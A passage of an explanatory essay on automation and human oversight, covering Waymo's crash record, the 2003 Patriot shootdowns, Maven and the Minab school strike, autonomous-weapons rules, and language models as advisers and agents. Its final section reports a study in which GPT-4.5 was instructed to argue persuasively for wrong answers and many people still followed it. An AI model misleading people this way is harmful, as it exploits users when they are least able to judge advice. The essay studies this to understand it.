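Improving a supervised car's software can make its driver less careful. If the car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, the driver soon learns to be careful. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, a typical American driver will see about one a year, after months of learning not to expect it. The second car is safer overall unless drivers become far worse at catching its mistakes, but each mistake is more likely to end in a crash.

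### How much safer Waymo's taxis are

Waymo, a sister company of Google, avoids this problem by removing the driver. Its taxis are Level 4, so they drive without supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. By the company's analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The table gives Waymo's published crash rates per million miles up to June 2026.

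| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. They had about 180, regardless of who was at fault. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes instead of the expected 404. Rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent lower than expected, perhaps because Waymo can do less to stop other people from hitting its cars.

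For this comparison, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and human crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also increases the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32 per cent of them to the police.

Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74 per cent. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still gives Waymo an advantage of 82 per cent. It also helps to answer the objection that empty taxis have nobody in them to injure. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), but Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

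Waymo employees have co-written much of the research the company highlights, as Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* points out, though Waymo publishes the raw data and journals have reviewed its methods. In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate per mile 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

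The two analyses differ more on individual cities than on the overall result. Waymo's biggest reduction in injury crashes was in San Francisco, at 90 per cent. In the insurers' study, the city's reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent, well below those in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Both figures could be right, because the studies cover different years and types of crash, but the overall result is more reliable than any ranking of cities.

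Some critics object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, as Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo replies that this average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Both arguments are reasonable. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would want a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo knows of no public data that would allow one.

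Jacobs also points out that half of Waymo's crashes in the insurers' study were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Slow streets make severe crashes less likely. Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive should remove part of this advantage, but the adjustment does not account for the time of day.

Nobody can yet say much about how driverless cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies self-driving car safety, estimates in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles before its death rate could be compared with theirs. A rough calculation supports him. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and 36,640 people died on US roads last year, so 271 million miles of average driving would involve about three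 deaths. With so few expected, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

Other companies are harder to judge because they do not publish how many driverless miles they cover, and crash counts without mileage can mislead. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

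### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Its safety comparison leaves out freeways, so the 82 per cent figure does not measure how well its cars drive there.

In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports, and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its taxis entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

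California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued tests with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the construction-zone incidents.

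Two recalls followed, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned a crash in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled, but after passing traffic hid the officer, it moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo had updated the software by the time this recall became public.

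This record is compatible with a low crash rate. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, while Waymo's own mistakes usually came from too much caution. Driving into a closed lane is a different kind of mistake, one that may cause no crash for months and then kill a construction worker. Crash statistics also leave out the harm done when a car blocks an ambulance, as Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out.

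Several driverless cars can also make the same mistake. Three Waymos entered the same closure, whereas if one human driver misreads a barrier, the next may not. However, one software update can correct the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers.

Police officers have the authority to stop traffic, but they can override a Waymo car only if its software recognises their signals. Streetsblog USA argues that regulators should test whether a vehicle recognises these signals before approving it, and should also define what remote staff may tell it to do.

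Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's taxis are highly automated but not autonomous, because the company uses remote staff. Waymo replies that an outside audit found its cars autonomous by the industry's standards. It says remote assistance gives a car extra information in unusual situations. Reimer uses "autonomous" to mean that the service works without people, while Waymo uses it to mean that the car does the driving. J3016 avoids the word because of this ambiguity.

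### Why people ride in cars that most drivers fear

In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and 61 per cent said they were afraid to. The share who were afraid rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, then fell. This wariness is consistent with the meta-analysis that found more negative responses to AI in transport than in business. Yet Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

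These figures are consistent. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so the 13 per cent who trust the technology number about 31 million. If every Waymo passenger took one ride a week, the company would need about half a million passengers, fewer than 2 per cent of that group. Waymo could therefore grow tenfold without persuading anyone who is afraid of the technology.

Some passengers may also ride in driverless taxis without trusting them much. Someone ordering a taxi compares one service with another, and may doubt Waymo's software but still prefer it to a stranger who drives too fast, or choose it because it is cheaper or arrives sooner. AAA asks how people feel about self-driving vehicles but not how much they trust human taxi drivers, so its survey cannot show that they trust software less.

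The survey is also national, and most respondents live where Waymo does not operate. They may be thinking of news reports or of a Tesla that needs supervision, while a Waymo passenger in Phoenix is judging a particular car on streets where it has driven for years.

Riding in an automated car seems to increase trust. Xu and colleagues (2018), in *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?*, gave 300 students a ride and found they trusted the technology more afterwards. Hartwich and colleagues (2019), in *The first impression counts*, found that trust rose after people's first experience of automated driving and stayed fairly steady after that. However, the participants knew they were in an experiment, and the researchers had good reason to make it safe.

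Such trust may not match how safe the cars are. At the rates Waymo publishes, an average human driver has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A passenger taking five-mile rides could therefore expect one injury crash in about 53,000 rides with a human driver, and one in about 300,000 rides with Waymo. A ride can show a passenger that the car brakes gently and stops at red lights, but no one could take enough rides to notice that it crashes less often than a human driver.

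## Air defence and targeting software

Cars have automatic emergency brakes because a driver may need more than a second to react. Warships and missile batteries have automatic modes for the same reason, but their software fires weapons, so a mistake can destroy a friendly aircraft.

### Why missile defences have automatic modes

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that most weapons that can find and attack targets on their own are defensive. People supervise these weapons, and militaries intend them to fire without approval only when an attack leaves too little time for a person to respond.

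How much time there is depends on how fast the attacking missile flies and how far away the radar detects it. An anti-ship missile can fly a few metres above the sea, where the curve of the Earth hides it. The greatest distance at which a ship's radar can detect it is roughly

distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres.

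The crew cannot spend all of the missile's flight time deciding what to do. Suppose the ship has to destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away, its own interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and the equipment needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and launch. The interceptor takes 3 seconds to fly 3 kilometres, so

time to decide = (detection distance − 3 km) ÷ missile speed − 13 seconds

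| Missile speed | Detected at | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 27.6 km | 69 seconds |
| 900 metres a second | 27.6 km | 14 seconds |
| 300 metres a second | 10 km | 10 seconds |

A crew that needs 30 seconds to check the track and agree to fire would manage easily in the first case and fail in the other two. It would also fail against four slow missiles arriving together if it had to handle them one at a time, which would take two minutes.

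Many defences offer a semi-automatic mode, in which a person approves each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. The power to stop the system helps little when the crew has only 14 seconds, because a crew that needs 30 seconds to judge whether to approve a shot needs about as long to judge whether to veto it. In such cases, the crew can properly decide only whether to switch the automatic mode on, and for that they need to know what else is in the sky.

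### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. Patriots twice hit allied aircraft, killing three people.

One was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Tornado's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the aircraft began its descent. The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based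 on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's crew saw a symbol on their radar display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an encrypted electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The battery could not also try an unencrypted challenge because it did not have the codes loaded.

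The crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists this "autonomous" operation among the causes, where "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer was acting independently of the crew.

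The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A report in The Times, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, put the aircraft about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the wrong classification to the destruction of the aircraft, but that includes more than the crew's decision. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, so they had a strong reason not to spend the minute checking.

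According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation cleared the crew of negligence, finding that they had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

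Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. The pilot thought it was an enemy battery and fired on it. The following week, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

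Agreement between three teams is a strong safeguard only if the teams have different information. If all three relied on similar software to label what was on their screens, they were likely to make the same mistake, as three flight computers running the same faulty program would.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, partly blamed the way the Army operated Patriot. The procedure was "largely automatic", and operators learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of fighting, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

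Because friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, most of the software's missile warnings can be false even if it recognises every missile and mislabels aircraft as missiles on only a small share of sorties.

| Missiles | Aircraft sorties | Sorties mislabelled | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
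| 900 | 41,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 96% |

The software is equally accurate in the last two rows, but a crew should believe nearly every warning in one and few in the other. Calibrated trust therefore depends on what is flying that day as well as on how accurate the software is, and the Patriot crews had learned a level of trust appropriate to a different war.

That trust also had benefits. The Board counted eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would be a disadvantage in a heavier attack, when there is less time for each decision. Its other proposals largely avoid this problem, because better electronic identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft would leave crews with fewer false warnings to judge. The identification system had already performed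 poorly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### When a weapon counts as autonomous

The crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so a person made the final decision. Patriot can still count as an autonomous weapon, because several definitions classify a weapon by what it can do.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

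The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition but puts more weight on what triggers the attack. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user may therefore not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

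British military doctrine published in 2017 sets a much stricter standard for autonomy. Under the doctrine, an automated system follows set rules with predictable results. An autonomous system has to understand a commander's broader intent and choose how to achieve it, so its individual actions may be unpredictable. This distinction is close to the uncertainty test that Cummings applies to machines in general.

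Three weapons count as autonomous under some definitions but not others. One is the loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross | British doctrine of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Autonomous, under supervision | Autonomous | Automated |
| Landmine | Outside the directive, which exempts mines | Autonomous, in a rudimentary form | Automated |
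| Loitering munition that finds its own target | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated, unless it can interpret a commander's intent |

A loitering munition is not autonomous under any of the three if an operator watches its video and picks the target. Even when it finds its own target, people decide in advance where it will fly, for how long, and what category of target it may attack, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. Writing in 2017, they described loitering munitions as the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously.

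Much of the disagreement is about what "unpredictable" means. A landmine is predictable in the British sense, because enough pressure always sets it off, but the soldier who buries it cannot predict whether that pressure will come from a tank or a school bus. The ICRC is concerned with this second kind of unpredictability. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), it contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable path. The Tornado case supports the ICRC's concern, because Patriot's software applied programmed criteria, yet nobody had foreseen that a friendly jet descending to its base would meet them.

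A broad definition does not require a broad ban. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them, but exempts supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning the weapons within its definition that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The British definition, by contrast, excludes almost every weapon now in use, so a ban based on it would require governments to give up little.

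### Maven and the school in Minab

Software that only recommends targets meets none of the three definitions, because people order the attack. The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 data sources to help staff find targets and plan operations.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes how US Central Command used Maven at the start of the war on Iran on 28 February 2026. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long each approval took, because many teams worked at once and much of the preparation came earlier.

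One of those targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base by 2017 and had a soccer pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

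Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that the strike resulted from many smaller failures. They blamed the old intelligence, the rush to finalise targets, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked the site, they made an error of omission, like a radiologist who misses a tumour that the software did not mark.

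Palantir denies that its software was to blame, the Los Angeles Times reports. The company says it is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence. After the strike, it added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that the missing check was technically possible, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since software can do everything its maker promised while its users expect more.

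How much Maven contributed is hard to judge. The database error predated the war and could have killed people without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mislocated their intended target and the databases they checked did not show the embassy's current address. But Maven helped staff process far more targets in the time available, so fewer people may have looked closely at each one.

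The public evidence also comes largely from one set of anonymous officials. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* repeat the same reporting without independently confirming it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

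### What a quick approval is worth

Critics of targeting software argue that a person who approves a target in a few seconds hardly changes the outcome. In +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an Israeli intelligence officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each person software had marked as a target in Gaza, and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine each target independently. No public account gives the time anyone spent approving the strike on Minab.

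Review time matters mainly because it lets reviewers look for information that the software did not use. A reviewer can check in 20 seconds that a location matches the record. At Minab the location matched, but the record was wrong. A recent satellite image might have saved the school, whereas another ten minutes with the same record would have achieved little.

That kind of review is slow but feasible. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to check each site against recent images, 1,000 targets take 500 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in five days, and one person would need 50. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, and it did not review the Minab site. Officials say such reviews had become routine in recent years, though it is unclear whether one would have caught this mistake.

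The case for automatic air defence therefore does not apply to attacks on a fixed building. A ship's crew has 14 seconds because a missile is approaching. The planners of the Iran strikes were short of time because the government wanted an overwhelming attack on the first day. The military reason was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and some targets, such as mobile launchers, do move. But the school had been visible from space for years, and checking it earlier would not have given away the attack.

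Defenders of human approval reply that it keeps someone legally responsible. "The commander remains accountable," the ICRC's Georgia Hinds says in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. The laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander who approves targets too quickly to verify them may break that rule, even if the software is usually right.

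The critics and the defenders can both be right, because responsibility for a mistake is different from the ability to prevent it. The legal duty could prevent mistakes if commanders expected to be held responsible for them and slowed down as a result, but so far these cases give them little reason to expect that. Nobody was charged or disciplined over the Tornado, because the crew had followed procedures that other people wrote. If the same reasoning applies to targeting software, responsibility should fall on the people who set the pace and reduced the checks, as well as on the person who gave the final approval.

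### What the Geneva talks may cover

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting international rules. A group of government experts has two years to develop the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

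In October, 163 states backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an agreement. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines instead. Russia's delegate argued in September that existing law already applies to these weapons and that there is no convincing case for further restrictions, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the United States also rejected the term "human control" in March and suggested "good faith human judgement and care".

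The experts will build on a text they finished in September. It affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and others weakened it in the last days of talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

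Shortly before the group adopted the final wording, its chair explained, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, not what its designers built it for. A weapon is still covered if people choose only a category of targets and the system picks among them, but apparently not if the people planning the attack have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular formation. A loitering munition that searches an area for any radar would therefore be covered, but apparently not one that its operators send against a convoy they have already found.

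Software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside this description, because it cannot engage anything without human intervention. This would be true however closely people followed its recommendations, whereas in European data protection law, heavy reliance on a credit score can turn the score into a decision. On this reading, the rules would cover a Patriot battery whose crew carefully approves every shot, because the system could fire without them, but not Maven, even if its users approved everything it proposed.

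Anthropic's terms of use drew nearly the same line. The company barred the US military from using its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, as Varella notes, but the military still used Claude in the war on Iran.

There are reasons to leave software that only recommends targets out of the rules on autonomous weapons. Military staff use databases, maps and ranking tools throughout their planning, and a definition broad enough to include Maven might also cover a spreadsheet of targets. The existing duty to verify targets applies whatever software the staff use. But some of the protections proposed for autonomous weapons address what went wrong at Minab. The 2025 draft would have governments train operators in a system's limits and reduce automation bias. The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because the use of other objects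 can change. Its example is a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. A military compound that becomes a school poses the same danger, whether a machine or a person gives the final order.

The experts could extend those protections to software that recommends targets without calling it a weapon, for example by requiring someone to check each proposed target against recent information from outside the system. Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended in 2017 that the talks look beyond targeting to how militaries use autonomy to process intelligence. If the experts keep the current description, the rules would cover Maven only if a military connected it to weapons that could attack without human intervention.

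## Language models as advisers and as agents

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can both advise and act. If someone asks how to free up space on a laptop, the model can serve as a decision aid by listing files that are probably safe to delete. If it has access to the laptop, the same model can delete the files itself, which makes it an acting system, or what developers call an agent. A mistake in the list does harm only if the person follows it, but an agent may delete the wrong files before anyone checks them.

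Targeting software and missiles are usually separate products, so a treaty can cover one and leave out the other. A single language model product can both advise and act, and a user can switch between the two by changing a setting.

### Advice from a model that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how far to rely on a model as they talk to it. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. In the first two experiments, they got 49 per cent right on average, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

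In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

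| Experiment | Saw correct answers? | Gave in to a model that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People relied much less on a model that had misled them when they received feedback, but the model's record made no detectable difference when they did not. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent is not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that people prefer a model that is always wrong.

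The figures are lower in Experiment 3 because participants were harder to persuade on the last question. In the first two experiments, that question was one the participant felt unsure of, and the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3 per cent would have switched by chance.

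On two-choice questions, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the best response is to pick the other answer. Participants in Experiment 1 had just seen the model fail four times out of four, yet 61 per cent still adopted its answer. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. They relied on a model they distrusted, probably because they had even less confidence in their own answer.

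In Experiment 2, participants without feedback resisted some of the model's false claims. When the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they sided with it 83 per cent of the time if it was always right and 53 per cent if it was always wrong. Resisting some claims did not make them more sceptical in the fifth conversation. They seem to have doubted particular answers without concluding that the model was a bad adviser.

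People were also better at resisting false claims when they were more confident in their first answer. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood among people who were 90 per cent confident, but only about 1 point among people who were 50 per cent confident. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when they were worst at telling good advice from bad. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to mislead, but those who described themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not.

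Experiment 3 also tested the effect of the conversation itself by showing another group only a message with the supposedly correct answer, giving no reasons and no chance to reply. Across all conditions, people agreed with these bare hints 17 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. With feedback, 25 per cent followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6 per cent followed one from a source that had always been wrong. People could therefore learn how reliable a source was without any rapport with it, and conversation made the source more persuasive.

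Unlike ordinary chatbots, whose mistakes usually come mixed with good advice, the adviser in the experiments was designed to argue for wrong answers. Participants earned nothing for being right, and they might have been more careful if they had been paid for correct answers. Five short conversations also cannot show what people learn over months of use. On the other hand, real users seldom get feedback as clear as the participants did. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a job application, for example, may never learn why the employer rejected them.

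Participants' trust in the model started high and fell when feedback revealed mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as the model proved reliable. Confidence in the forecasting model fell in much the same way in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, but in this study losing confidence was the right response. Participants were less successful at working out why the model was wrong. In Experiment 1, those whose model was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

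### What the comparison with human advisers measures

In Experiment 4, 263 people recruited online discussed the questions with either a newer model, GPT-5, or another participant. They all saw the correct answers afterwards. Participants agreed with GPT-5 in 83 per cent of all conversations and with human advisers in 65 per cent. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's own answer, so the rates for conversations in which the two disagreed at first are more informative.

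| Adviser | First conversation, if they disagreed | Last conversation, after four right answers | Last conversation, after two right and two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 50% | 51% | 45% |

The model's lead over the human advisers was largest after it had been right four times and much smaller after a mixed record. The humans gained almost nothing from four right answers. People may expect software to keep performing as it has before. Alternatively, the human advisers may have earned little credit because they happened to be right but could not explain why.

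The human advisers were at a disadvantage. They were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of physics or practice in debating. The researchers assigned them a side at random, and 48 per cent of the time it was the opposite of their own answer. Their typical message had 56 characters, compared with 237 for GPT-5. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The human advisers also gave up their assigned side in 39 of 614 conversations, while GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

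The experiment therefore compares a fluent, well-informed debater with an amateur who may not believe what they are saying. It provides little evidence about whether people trust AI more than humans as such, because nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Beliefs about AI may still have contributed, since 94 per cent of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. But 53 per cent of those who talked to a human also thought it was an AI, and the human advisers persuaded them about as often as they persuaded the rest. This suggests that what the adviser wrote mattered more than what people took it to be, though the evidence is weak because the guesses were not random.

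Researchers could separate trust from persuasion by adding the two labels that Logg and colleagues used. They could show all participants the messages that GPT-5 wrote, but tell half the participants that a physics teacher wrote the messages. Any difference in agreement would then come from the label.

Jones and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026, by Hackenburg and others, in which models influenced political opinions as effectively as professional political consultants and expert debaters. In a third, by Liu and colleagues, models were better than ordinary participants at convincing people of both true and false statements. Effects in this field are typically 5 to 15 percentage points, while Jones and colleagues measured shifts of up to 48 points. The difference is partly because people hold political opinions more firmly than guesses about physics.

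Matching a political consultant at persuasion is a much higher standard than beating an amateur, but a consultant is not necessarily an expert in the subject. Someone who wants advice on a lease would compare a chatbot with a lawyer. The closest evidence on that kind of choice comes from physicians, whose accuracy fell by similar amounts whether wrong advice was attributed to AI or to a human expert. Models can therefore be as persuasive as human professionals without people trusting AI more than they trust experts.

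Language models are inconsistent about whether to trust human experts or algorithms. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports that eight models tested in 2024 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to bet on the algorithm when shown both track records, even when the algorithm had clearly done worse.

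### From suggestion to unattended action

Programming tools show how a model moves from advising to acting. A programmer can ask a chatbot for a command that deletes old test files, then copy the command and run it. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can run the command itself, but in its original default setting it asks permission before each action. The programmer can turn these requests off and let the agent work unattended.

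These arrangements correspond roughly to levels 4, 5 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the programmer is away, the chatbot's command stays on the screen and the agent's permission request remains unanswered. With permission requests turned off, the agent deletes the files while the programmer is away, and a wrong command may delete files that someone still needs.

Even an unattended agent of this kind starts work because someone asked it to. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026) surveys systems that predict what a person needs and act before being asked. Such a system has to decide whether to act at all, whereas the user of a programming agent has already made that decision.

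A request still leaves many choices open. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction set off about 10 actions by the agent.

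Users who knew the most about the task got the agent to do the most per instruction. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions, and a novice's to about 5. By contrast, the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment used advice less than amateurs did. Experts using an agent can specify a job precisely and check the result, so they may lose little control by handing over a large piece of work. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of troubled sessions without having written any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

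However, the link between expertise and delegation may be partly circular. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, based partly on how precisely the user gave instructions, and precise instructions are also likely to produce longer runs of work.

### What an approval is evidence of

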